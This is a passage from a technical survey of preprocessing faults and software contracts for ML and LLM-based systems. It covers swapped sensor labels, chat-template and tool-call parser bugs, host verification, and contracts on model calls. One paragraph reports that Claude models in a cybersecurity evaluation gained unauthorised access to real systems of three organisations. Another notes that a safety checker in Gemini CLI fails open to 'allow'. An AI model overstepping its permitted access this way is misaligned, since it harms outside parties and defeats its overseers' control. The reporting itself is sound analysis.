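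At first they combined the two tables with their columns in different orders: A, B, C, D for the volume table and C, D, A, B for the label table. The network was therefore learning to detect person C's speech from person A's badge. They also assumed that the badges and the camera had started at the same time, which shifted the labels by about 20 minutes.

The models fitted the training and validation data well, so neither mistake was visible in the validation results. The data would also have passed a schema check, because every volume was plausible and every label was 0 or 1. Comparing the distribution of each table before and after the mix-up would have shown little or no difference.

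Ovaska and colleagues don't explain how a network could score well on labels that belonged to someone else. One possible reason is that the validation data closely resembled the training data. Each input was a three-second window of 60 readings, and successive windows overlapped heavily. If the team shuffled the windows before dividing them into five groups for validation, about 96% of the windows in a validation group had an immediate neighbour in the training data. A network can do well on such windows by memorising the neighbours and their labels.

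The researchers often found their coding errors when they had to present their progress, and they recommend code reviews. They also recommend a simple physical check. Everyone in the meeting clapped together at the start, which produced a spike in the volume recorded by every badge and was easy to see in the video. At a second meeting, the badge system's clock was off by more than a minute, and the clapping let them correct it.

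Ovaska and colleagues recorded that second meeting as a test set only after they had chosen the model. The model had scored 97.3% in validation, averaging its accuracy on speech and on silence, but only 66.6% on the new meeting. They suspect that the first meeting did not represent meetings in general. Separately collected data would also have exposed the swapped labels, since a network that uses data from the wrong badge can't do well in a new meeting.

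### Information that teams did not pass on

In the phone and badge cases, the necessary facts existed but did not reach the person writing the code. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute studied this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021). Data scientists build a model, software engineers integrate it into a product, and operations staff run the product. Each group makes assumptions about the others' work.

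The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners for an hour each between November 2019 and July 2020. They counted an example as a mismatch only if somebody had made an incorrect assumption about part of the system and shared information would have prevented the problem. Two researchers judged each passage independently and a third settled disagreements with them. They found 140 mismatches, caused by 232 pieces of missing information:

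| Subject of the missing information | Share of the total | Most common gap, with its share of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data; specifications and interfaces (17% each) |
| Operational environment | 16% | Run-time metrics, logs and feedback (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected the data (48%) |
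| Development environment | 9% | Languages, tools and libraries (45%) |
| Operational data | 8% | Statistics of the live data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How someone prepared the data (62%) |

Most preprocessing faults belong in the last two rows, which are the smallest. One interviewee in operations described a prototype that received its data through a long chain of processing steps. The deployed version had to read directly from the sensors, so somebody had to rebuild the whole chain.

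Lewis and colleagues then asked 31 people, 15 of whom they had interviewed, how important each kind of information was. All 31 rated the syntax and meaning of the operational data as important or very important, although the interviews had produced only three examples of gaps in this information. The interviews had produced 20 examples for run-time metrics, but these received the most "not important" answers. The researchers attribute this to the small number of respondents who worked in operations.

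The percentages are based on the experiences of people the researchers already knew, most of them data scientists. The study also excluded any problem that sharing information could not have solved. It is useful evidence of where information gets lost, but it can't show how often that loss makes systems fail.

The researchers proposed a machine-readable descriptor for each part of the system, written in JSON Schema. Each mismatch would become a formula that a program can check. Some formulas compare two declared values, and one applies a chi-square test to the training data and the live data. For the phone app, the model's descriptor would give the scale as −1 to 1 and the app's would give it as 0 to 1. A formula requiring the two scales to be equal would catch this fault, which a comparison of ranges would miss. The data must also match the descriptors. The Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster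 file caused a problem because its data did not match its specification.

### Chat templates and tool-call parsers

Language models also need preprocessing. A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, along with descriptions of the tools that the model may call, but the model takes a single sequence of tokens as input. A chat template is a small program, usually supplied with the model, that writes the messages and tool descriptions into that sequence and marks where each turn begins. After the model responds, a parser finds the tool calls in its output and turns them into data that the harness can act on.

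Many companies can host the same open-weight model because its developer has published the trained weights. Each host chooses its own serving software and settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined late-2025 measurements of such services and concluded that a model's name is not enough to identify what the customer gets.

A well-documented case involves Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer sent about 4,000 test requests to the model on vLLM. Moonshot's own service had answered these requests with 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls and 30 invalid ones. The engineer found three faults:

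1. Kimi's template needed a setting that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that it explicitly declares, and Kimi's template accepted this one without declaring it. vLLM dropped the setting without a warning, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply.
2. When an earlier message contained a tool call and no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template could handle only text, so it printed the list, brackets included, into the middle of the prompt.
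3. Kimi labels its tool calls in the form "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained calls from another system with labels such as "search:0", the model sometimes imitated them. The parser looked for the full stop, failed to find it and discarded a call that was otherwise valid.

The engineer located the first fault by building the prompt with the template outside vLLM and sending the finished text to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the model was working and that vLLM was applying the template incorrectly. Qiu and colleagues had located preprocessing faults on phones in much the same way.

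Blame is hard to assign under Meyer's rule here. In the first case, vLLM followed its own policy and the template worked when it received the setting, but the interface between them did not specify the setting. The third case involved a condition that only Moonshot's service enforced. The service renames all the old labels before they reach the model, but a company that downloads the weights does not get this step.

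After Moonshot updated the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 1,007 and 971), but the model now also made more than 300 invalid calls. Some were to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

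*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports a similar effect in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which called the wrong tool in 23 of 100 tasks. Using the official chat template reduced this only to 22, but forcing the output to follow the tool's schema reduced it to 0. The same study ran five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder through a mismatched interface. The server recognised no tool calls from any of them, although up to 80 of 100 outputs from the 32-billion-parameter version contained one (about 72 after allowing for misclassification). Someone looking only at the server's results would conclude that these models can't use tools.

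Developers can also train a model to depend less on one format. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another family of open models, trained on all nine combinations of three ways of describing tools and three ways of writing calls. This training weakens the model's assumption about its input, but it doesn't help if the host leaves out part of the prompt or the parser discards the call.

### Comparing hosts with the official service

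Customers usually see only a model's name, price and speed. Moonshot wrote the K2 Vendor Verifier, a public test of companies that host Kimi K2, because performance varied between hosts and was hard to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*).

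It measures two things. The first is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same prompts as the official one. Precision is the share of the host's calls that occur where the official service also made one, and recall is the share of the official calls that the host reproduces. The test combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

After the fixes, the model on vLLM had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. On the second measure, 76% of the calls matched the tool's schema.

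Even a perfect host would not reach an F1 of 100%, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model always calls a tool on 1,000 of the prompts and calls one half the time on another 600. Two runs of the same service would each make about 1,300 calls but agree on only about 1,150 of them, for an F1 of 88%. A test therefore needs a threshold that allows for this variation, and EvalScope gives a rough threshold of 0.73. Neither measure tests whether a call was a good idea or whether its arguments were true. A mistake that the official service also makes counts as correct.

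The differences between hosts appear to be large. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI* lists similarity to the official service as 70.49% for Nebius, 49.12% for Chutes and 48.93% for AtlasCloud, all running the September 2025 version of the model. The page is a machine-written summary of Moonshot's project, so the figures need confirmation. They may also be out of date, since a host can fix a template quickly.

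Moonshot released a broader test with a later model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many reports of poor results came from hosts or users choosing the wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Moonshot now enforces the correct settings in its own service when the model is reasoning at length. Moonshot also found widespread differences between hosts that the settings did not explain.

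The new test first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then runs five benchmarks. One repeats the tool-call comparison, another uses long mathematical answers to reveal faults that don't show up in short ones, and a third tests coding. The other two use pictures, and one of these, MMMU Pro, was included specifically to check how the host prepares images. Moonshot's own service scores 78.8% on it. On a set of 1,000 questions, such a score would vary by chance by about 1.3 points either way (one standard error). The test would therefore easily detect a fault that lowered the score as much as the wrong scale or channel order did in the phone experiment, but it could miss one with an effect as small as that of the wrong resizing method. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

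Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, publishes a similar verifier for its M2 model. EvalScope's *minimax verifier* describes several checks, including whether a tool call's arguments match the schema. It always checks for responses that contain the model's reasoning but no answer, which it calls the most common fault in deployments.

Researchers have also tried to audit hosts using only the text they return. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sends a host the same request many times, with a limited set of possible answers, and compares how often each answer comes back with how often it should. A second test looks for rare but large deviations in long outputs.

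*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts legitimately use different sampling settings and default instructions, so a simple comparison may wrongly suggest that one is secretly using another model. To account for these differences, its method first estimates one adjustment for the whole batch of responses, then counts the responses that still look unusual. The study tested the method on 26 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that it assumed were honest.

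*AgentProv* (2026) also checked the number of tokens in the prompt, which hosts usually report for billing. If this number is consistently higher than the auditor's own count for the same messages, the host has probably added instructions. The reported count was consistently higher for five of nine endpoints. An existing test based on the returned text rejected all five, but that test cannot distinguish a different model from the same model with a longer prompt. One of the five had only seven extra tokens, which could also come from a slightly different chat template.

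## Contracts for deep-learning libraries and input conditions inferred from a model

Someone who trains a new network has no reference to compare its answers with, whereas a company that hosts Kimi K2 can use Moonshot's own service. If the deep-learning library accepts a wrong setting, the only symptom may be poor accuracy. Researchers at Iowa State University and elsewhere have tried to specify the conditions that library calls and input data must meet, first by attaching contracts to library functions and later by calculating input conditions from a trained network's weights.

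### Attaching checks to Keras

*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program for recognising handwritten digits, written with Keras, a Python library for building and training neural networks. The correct version reaches about 99% accuracy on its training images. A version with three mistakes also runs without an error message, but reaches 9.78%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The programmer left the pixel values between 0 and 255 instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1. The last layer applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0, instead of softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The program also uses the wrong loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

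Deep-learning libraries need contracts that cover more than the arguments of a single call, which are all an ordinary precondition covers. ReLU is a good choice for the inner layers and wrong only for the last one, but a check on the call that adds a layer can't determine whether another will follow. The right loss function depends on the output layer, which an earlier call created. Other conditions, such as whether the loss is still falling, can be checked only during training.

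The method of Ahmed and colleagues, DL Contract, gives the writer of a contract access to the whole model, the data and the training history. The library's developers write each check once and attach it to a function, so people who use the library don't have to change their programs. In shortened form, the contract for unscaled data is:

```
@new_contract
def data_normalization(x):
    spread = np.max(x) - np.min(x)
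    if spread > 2.0:
        raise ContractException("normalize the data")

@contract(x='data_normalization')
def fit(self, x, y): ...
```

The function `fit` trains the network. With raw pixels the spread is 255, so the program stops before training starts. The limit of 2 is rough, however. It accepts data scaled to either 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, so it would miss the scaling fault from the phone experiments. It also rejects data correctly converted to standard deviations from the average, because those values easily run from −3 to 3.

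Other contracts are postconditions on training. One checks for overfitting, in which a network improves on its training examples while getting worse on others. After `fit` finishes, the contract compares each pass through the training data with the one before, and reports a violation if the loss on separate validation data rose even once while the training loss did not. If a healthy run has a 10% chance of a random rise at each of 11 comparisons, the contract rejects 69% of healthy runs.

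Ahmed and colleagues wrote 15 contracts, eight of them on training problems, and tried them on programs from four earlier benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOTRAINER | 195 of 203 | 3 of 188 |
| DeepLocalize | 39 of 41 | 10 of 41 |
| NeuraLint | 13 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| UMLAUT | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 259 of 272 | 18 of 257 |

AUTOTRAINER accounts for most of the totals, and it suits the method unusually well because five of the contracts target the same five training problems that its programs contain. DeepLocalize and NeuraLint took their programs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the code-sharing site GitHub. The contracts flagged 15 of the 57 correct programs in these two sets (26%). Ahmed and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to randomness in training.

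The checks lengthened running time by about 15% on average. They added about two seconds to programs that take three seconds, but only 1–2% to the running time of image classifiers that train for more than 20 minutes. They can also save time, because a faulty program stops at the first violation. For example, one classifier that would have trained for 22 minutes stopped after 29 seconds.

In a user study, 20 people, mostly doctoral students, each received three faulty programs. Nobody found any of the faults with ordinary Keras. Participants could find and fix them with the contracts' messages, and 90% rated the contracts as helpful or very helpful for finding bugs. The test favoured the contracts because they covered the faults and their messages suggested the remedies. The contracts don't cover faults in the initial weights, so a programmer with such a fault gets no message and may conclude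 that the program is fine.

### Which contracts programmers need

A study by an overlapping group collected the rules that programmers break in practice. Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, started from 51,674 Stack Overflow questions that contained code and concerned TensorFlow, scikit-learn, Keras or PyTorch. They kept 1,565 with well-rated, accepted answers, and extracted 413 informal contracts from them. The most common kinds were:

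| What the contract concerns | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The value of one argument | 28.4% | Set a seed if a random shuffle must give the same result every time |
| A call that becomes necessary at some point | 16.4% | If a layer returns a whole sequence, apply the next layer to each element |
| A machine-learning type | 15.2% | Multiply only arrays whose elements have a permitted numeric type |
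| A fixed order of calls | 9.3% | Start the input queue after creating a file reader, or the program hangs |
| A value that makes another call necessary | 7.3% | Scale the data if the chosen classifier is a support vector machine |

Model construction accounted for 30.1% of the violations, evaluation for 15.9% and training for 15.2%. In scikit-learn and PyTorch, about 22% occurred in data preprocessing. Checking these early calls could stop a mistake before it affects later stages, where its cause is harder to find. On average, 57% of the violations led to a crash, often with an unhelpful message. For example, a programmer who loaded saved weights into a model before defining its layers got only an error about an out-of-range list index.

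Khairunnesa and colleagues found only a handful of violations that called for checks during a run, such as one for overfitting. In the DL Contract experiments, 418 of the 474 reported violations were training problems. Much of the difference comes from AUTOTRAINER, which collects training failures. Stack Overflow is biased in the opposite direction, because programmers ask about problems they notice. They may never ask about a network that reaches 85% accuracy when it could have reached 92%. The survey is therefore better evidence about mistakes with visible effects, such as crashes, than about silent failures.

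### Working backwards from an output

A person who receives a trained network needs to know what conditions its input data should meet. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool intended to calculate these conditions from the network's weights. It builds on Edsger Dijkstra's idea of a weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on a program's starting state that guarantees a given result. DeepInfer starts from a condition on the network's output and derives conditions on its inputs, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues, in their work on TaxiNet, derived conditions on a network's outputs.

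Take a network with one neuron, y = max(0, 2x − 1), and suppose that we require y ≥ 3. Since 3 is greater than 0, this holds only if

2x − 1 ≥ 3, so 2x ≥ 4, so x ≥ 2.

The condition x ≥ 5 would also guarantee the result but would needlessly exclude inputs such as 3. The condition x ≥ 1.9 would be too weak, because an input of 1.9 gives 2.8. If an earlier layer computes x = 4u − 2, its output must satisfy x ≥ 2, and the same method gives u ≥ 1. Repeating this step for each earlier layer gives a condition on the original data.

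Whole layers are harder. Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ and we again require y ≥ 3. The weakest precondition is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, which sets no limit on either input alone. DeepInfer produces a separate limit for each input by using an approximate inverse of the weight matrix W from the method of least squares,

γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

For the weights 1 and 1, γ contains 0.5 and 0.5, so the condition becomes x₁ ≥ 1.5 and x₂ ≥ 1.5. This is no longer the weakest precondition, because the inputs 1 and 5 violate it although their sum is 6.

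If a weight is negative, the result may not even be a precondition. For y = x₁ − x₂, γ contains 0.5 and −0.5. The published rules keep the direction of the inequality, so they give x₁ ≥ 1.5 and x₂ ≥ −1.5. The inputs 2 and 4 satisfy both limits, but y is −2. The rules also subtract a neuron's constant term after applying the inverse rather than before, so for the single neuron above they give x ≥ 3/2 + 1 = 2.5 instead of x ≥ 2. DeepInfer's limits are therefore better understood as rules of thumb based on the weights than as preconditions in Dijkstra's sense.

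### From violated limits to a verdict

DeepInfer first applies the limits to a validation set. For each feature (a column of the input table), it counts the rows that violate the limit, and it uses the average of these counts as a threshold. It then counts the violations of each feature's limit in new data. If more features have counts above the threshold than below it, DeepInfer labels the network's prediction incorrect. If fewer do, it labels the prediction correct. It labels a tie uncertain.

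Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks that answer yes-or-no questions about four tables of data. They compared it with SelfChecker, which checks a network's activations against those it produced on the training data. For high-accuracy networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.84 for DeepInfer, against 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. DeepInfer was also 3.27 times as fast in deployment.

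Recall here is the share of correct predictions that DeepInfer accepts, so a tool that accepted every prediction would have a recall of 1. The first diabetes network made correct predictions for 119 of 153 patients. Accepting all of its predictions would give an F1 of 0.875. DeepInfer's F1 was 0.874, and it flagged one of the 34 wrong predictions.

A useful checker must flag wrong predictions more often than right ones. Adding up the published counts for all the networks gives:

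| Data | Networks | Correct predictions flagged | Wrong predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 1 of 427 (0.2%) | 1 of 185 (0.5%) |
| House prices | 4 | 5 of 586 (0.9%) | 38 of 582 (6.5%) |
| Bank customers | 12 | 1,804 of 12,836 (14.1%) | 1,509 of 12,556 (12.0%) |
| German credit | 9 | 392 of 1,782 (22.0%) | 4 of 18 (22.2%) |

DeepInfer did noticeably better than chance only on the house-price data, where it still missed more than 90% of the wrong predictions. On the bank-customer data, it flagged correct predictions slightly more often than wrong ones. These networks had a stated accuracy of about 80% but were right only half the time on the new data, which is the kind of drop that a check on input assumptions ought to help with.

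The counts are somewhat uncertain. For the first diabetes network, one of the paper's tables shows DeepInfer accepting 108 predictions, while another implies 151. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce the results with the original data and networks. DeepInfer's developers told the replicators that the results varied because of randomness in the inference phase, although limits calculated from fixed weights should not change between runs. The replicators also found that the names of two bank networks were swapped between folders of the published files.

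The comparison with SelfChecker is also weak. SelfChecker crashed on five of the bank networks, and its developers explained that they had evaluated it on image networks with more than eight layers. The two tools' scores also appear to use different definitions of a positive case. Each of the credit networks made 198 correct predictions and two wrong ones. For six of them, the SelfChecker results contain two positive cases, while the DeepInfer results contain 198.

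### What the correlation supports

Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violated limits and incorrect predictions, and of 0.98 between satisfied limits and correct ones. Each network contributes one data point, with counts totaled over its whole test set. The bank data have 2,116 rows and 28 features, so DeepInfer makes 59,248 comparisons for each bank network, but it makes only 1,224 for each diabetes network. A larger test set produces more violations and more wrong predictions even if the two are unrelated.

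Pooling the published counts for all 29 networks gives a correlation of about 0.88, as reported. Within datasets, the correlation is −0.73 for diabetes, −0.90 for house prices and −0.38 for bank customers. It is undefined for credit, because every network made two errors. The diabetes and house-price values mean little because each comes from only four networks, but the correlations within datasets do not support the claim that a prediction is more likely to be wrong when its input violates more limits.

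That claim is also open to doubt in principle, because DeepInfer computes its verdicts from the weights and the inputs alone. If someone reversed every label in the test data, every correct prediction would become wrong and vice versa, but the verdicts would not change. Likewise, limits derived from the network that Ovaska and colleagues trained on the wrong person's badge would describe what that network computes, but would not reveal that the labels were swapped. Any link between the limits and the correctness of predictions has to come from the data, for instance if a network makes most of its errors on unusual inputs.

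The output condition in the experiments required an output of at least 0.95. In a network that outputs the probability of diabetes, a confident and correct "no" is an output near 0, so it fails this condition.

Even an exact weakest precondition would add little at run time. By definition, it holds exactly when the network's output meets the requirement, so a monitor could run the network and check the output instead. It would be more useful before the system runs. If the precondition for the single neuron is x ≥ 2 and the data schema permits values from 0 to 5, an engineer can see that some permitted inputs will produce outputs below 3.

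### Contracts written by language models

In ordinary code, programmers often write the assumptions in comments, where a program can't check them. Endres and colleagues (2024) asked language models to turn such comments into postconditions. Richter and Wehrheim (2025) found in *Beyond Postconditions* that models given this task typically ignore the assumptions about inputs.

One of their examples is a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number n, where the programmer assumes that n is greater than 1 and not itself prime. The generated postcondition required the result to be a prime factor of n. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a condition, then reported a bug in the function for n = 1. The function was correct and the input was invalid, so under Meyer's rule the caller would be at fault, but no precondition excluded that input. The postcondition was also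 too weak, because for n = 12 it accepts 2, although the right answer is 3.

Richter and Wehrheim then asked for preconditions and postconditions together, on 164 short Python problems. They called a contract sound if it admits only valid inputs and the correct program satisfies it on all of them. In practice, a contract passed if CrossHair found no counterexample within 60 seconds. The share of sound contracts on the first attempt was:

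| Model | Asked for postconditions only | Asked for both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 11.5% | 66.7% |

Much of the neglect therefore came from not asking for preconditions, rather than from an inability to write them. The test suite had hidden the problem because it contains only valid inputs, and GPT-5's postconditions passed it 86.6% of the time. Asking for preconditions also improved the postconditions. Even when Richter and Wehrheim supplied the correct precondition in both cases, postconditions written as part of a full contract were sound about 10 percentage points more often than those written alone.

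Another test of the contracts used 31 real bugs in student-level programs. CrossHair found 14 of them with the full contracts from each model, and three to five with only the postconditions. It could confirm 19 with contracts written by people. One program converted the time to clock-hand angles and went wrong from 12 o'clock onwards. Given only a postcondition, CrossHair reported a failure at hour −1, where the program's behaviour is undefined. With a precondition that limited the time to a 24-hour clock, it found the real fault at hour 12.

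A sound contract can still be weak. Only 29.9% of GPT-5's full contracts were both sound and strong enough for CrossHair to catch every faulty version of the program. The problems were public, so the models may have seen them in training. They were also short, and larger programs with poor comments would probably be harder.

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) examines whether models can write full preconditions and postconditions from a plain-language description. Earlier studies examined partial ones. A partial postcondition for a sorting function might require only that the output has the same length as the input, so it would accept a list sorted in the wrong order. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) covers only postconditions, but it measures separately whether correct code satisfies a postcondition and whether the postcondition exposes faulty code. It tests five models, giving them the code, the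 comments or both.

*FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps the conditions in plain language. A language model works through a function one statement at a time, linking the conditions as in Hoare's rule for sequential composition. The system also tries to translate the conditions into formulas for a solver. If a condition is ambiguous, its formula usually contains an undefined function. The system then discards the formula and leaves the reasoning to the language model, which is less precise.

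These tools depend on someone having expressed the intention somewhere. Khairunnesa and colleagues sampled the Keras and TensorFlow documentation and found that it did not mention many of the mistakes in their collection. One of these was using ReLU in the output layer of certain classifiers, which is closely related to the fault in the digit program. A language model that reads only the documentation cannot find a rule against such a mistake.

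## Contracts on the calls a program makes to a language model

STORM, an open-source program that writes encyclopaedia-style articles, first sends the user's topic to a language model, with instructions to answer "Yes." if the topic is suitable and "No." with a reason if it isn't. The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the reply is "no" in lower case or "I can't help with that".

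*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 popular open-source systems that hand part of their logic to language models, such as coding agents, research tools and personal assistants. These systems contain 13.4 million lines of code and 496 call sites, which are places where the program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. The replies contained 917 separate outputs, and 48% of these could decide what the program did next or run as code. Of those outputs, 73% took effect without a person seeing them first.

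### When a condition applies and how firmly it holds

Weng and colleagues divide the contract for a call into three parts. Preconditions limit when the program makes the call and with which inputs. A stock-trading program, for example, should identify the stock before it calls the model. Prompt constraints shape the request through instructions, a required output format or fixed settings. Postconditions limit which replies the program accepts, for example by requiring that a tool call name a tool the program offered. Nobody can prove in advance that a model's reply will satisfy a postcondition, so it holds reliably only if the program checks it.

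Each condition also has one of three levels of assurance:

| Level | What the program does | When the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | States the condition to the model and never checks it | When the model makes a mistake or follows misleading text in its input |
| Code-checked | Tests the condition and rejects or repairs a bad value | When the check has a bug |
| Capability-bound | Withholds the means to violate the condition, such as a tool | Never, by definition |

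TradingAgents, a program in which several language models act as financial analysts, shows the difference between requirements that code checks and those that are prompt-only. The prompt for its market analyst asks it to request at most eight technical indicators (statistics of past prices, such as a moving average) and to use their exact names. The code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. The limit and the names are therefore prompt-only, and a request for eleven indicators, one of them misspelled, passes the check.

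A few lines of code would raise this rule to the second level. Before running the tool, the program would test whether

number of indicators ≤ 8, and every name is on the permitted list,

and would ask for a new reply if either part failed. For the third level, a programmer could give the tool eight slots that take only permitted names, and have the server stop the model from generating anything else. Moonshot's Enforcer does this for tool names. The model would then have no way to request a ninth indicator.

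Moving a condition to a higher level makes it firmer, but not better. All three versions would accept eight correctly spelled indicators even if they were useless for the stock in question. Still, many programs miss easy improvements. Across 27 of the 40 systems, Weng and colleagues found 268 conditions on the form of a request or reply that code could have checked but that appeared only in the prompt.

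The third level also requires that the boundary exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the company ran with an outside partner on the assumption, stated in the prompt, that the models had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two organisations had left access open, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three other organisations. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration. It now asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to replace the prompt's claim that there is no access with the instruction "You should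 not access the internet", which still applies if the configuration is wrong.

### The contract a call needs and the contract it has

Reading a program's code shows which checks exist, but not which ones are missing. Weng and colleagues therefore reconstructed two contracts for each call, using four AI agents that worked separately:

1. The first read the code and described what the call was for, without mentioning how the program implemented it.
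2. The second saw only this description and derived the expected contract. It could include a condition only if it could show a failure that would occur without it, if the condition rejected no legitimate reply, and if the other conditions didn't already imply it.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions that the program actually imposed.
4. The fourth compared the two contracts.

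Three of the paper's authors checked the results of every step, in full or on a sample, and made 17,428 judgments in total.

The comparison covered 2,699 expected conditions, and 63% of them had a gap:

| Part of the contract | Existing conditions that code checks | Expected conditions with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 86% | 62% |
| In the prompt | 25% | 47% |
| On the reply | 97% | 72% |

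Programs often check a language model's replies, but inadequately. They tend to check a reply's form, such as whether it parses, and neglect its content, such as whether the proposed action was among those offered. In most cases where checking fell short, the program checked the property only for some values or on some code paths.

Code checks appear both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 26 of 492 sites (5.3%) satisfy their whole expected contract. The 5.3% is less informative than it looks, because it follows largely from the 63% of expected conditions that are not fully met. A typical task at a call site has four expected conditions. If each had an independent 37% chance of being fully met, all four would be met only 0.37⁴ = 1.9% of the time. A fairer summary is that the median call site satisfies a third of its contract.

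Some checks do harm because they detect an error and then handle it badly, as the Ariane 5 software did with its overflow. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safeguard that sends a proposed tool call to a model, which must answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later safeguards would stop the call if they received an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead.

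The gap rates depend on whether the expected contracts are right. The reviewers agreed closely on these contracts, scoring 0.95 out of 1 on an agreement measure suited to cases where nearly all answers are the same, and 0.60 on a more common measure that tends to be low in such cases. But they were judging conditions that an AI agent had proposed, and it is easier to agree that a proposed condition is reasonable than to arrive at the same list independently. Another team might well find different gap rates.

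### Which gaps cause harm

Weng and colleagues also traced what would happen if a bad reply got through each of the 1,697 gaps. They excluded 83% of the gaps, for example because a later check would stop the bad value or nothing important used it. For 114 gaps (7%), enforcing the missing condition would have blocked or narrowed a path to harm.

These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. Some could be triggered without an attacker. For example, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, is supposed to choose a tool from a list of candidates. When the list was empty, the model made up an identifier that happened to match a real tool in the full catalogue, and the program accepted it in all five runs. Patches of 1 to 366 lines stopped the original failure for all 38 faults and completely removed 23 of them.

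In 15 of the 22 cases where a fault did not trigger, this was because the model or its host refused to produce the bad value. The tests used one model, and a developer who switches to another may lose this protection without changing any code.

The 7% figure measures security. The researchers counted a gap as harmless if it could only make a run fail or lower the quality of the result. A trading report based on the wrong indicator could therefore count as harmless, although it is a typical silent failure.

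### Temporal contracts in ContrAgent

Checking a single call isn't enough for a rule such as "no refund before approval", which depends on the order of several calls. Xiao and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Their system, ContrAgent, treats a run as a sequence of tool calls and tests simple facts about each one, such as which tool the agent called and with what amount. In one of their examples, an agent may issue refunds of up to $42 after an approval. Its guarantee is

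(no refund) until approval, and always (refund ⇒ amount ≤ 42).

A suitable assumption is that the service that holds the company's policy always supplies valid authorisation data. ContrAgent monitors the assumption and guarantee formulas during the run and gives the contract one of three verdicts. FAIL means the agent has broken the guarantee and nothing it does later can repair this. IDLE means the environment has irreparably broken the assumption, so the contract no longer binds the agent. ACTIVE applies in all other cases.

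| Event | State of the guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | Approval still to come | ACTIVE |
| The agent obtains approval | Refunds now allowed | ACTIVE |
| The agent proposes a refund of $50 | Broken, because 50 > 42 | FAIL |
| The agent proposes a refund of $40 instead | Intact | ACTIVE |

ContrAgent checks the $50 refund before the refund tool runs. It blocks the call, removes it from the record and sends the agent a short explanation, so the agent can try again. If the policy service had returned invalid data at the second step, the verdict would have been IDLE. ContrAgent would also have intervened then, but it would have reported the service as the cause.

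A contract can stay ACTIVE while the agent has yet to take a required action. Suppose another rule requires a confirmation message after every refund. The agent can send the message at any point after the refund, so the verdict becomes FAIL only if the session ends without one. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such outstanding actions before the session closes.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. The company's procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. With 40 tasks per field and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the averages were:

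| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s more |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s more |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s more |

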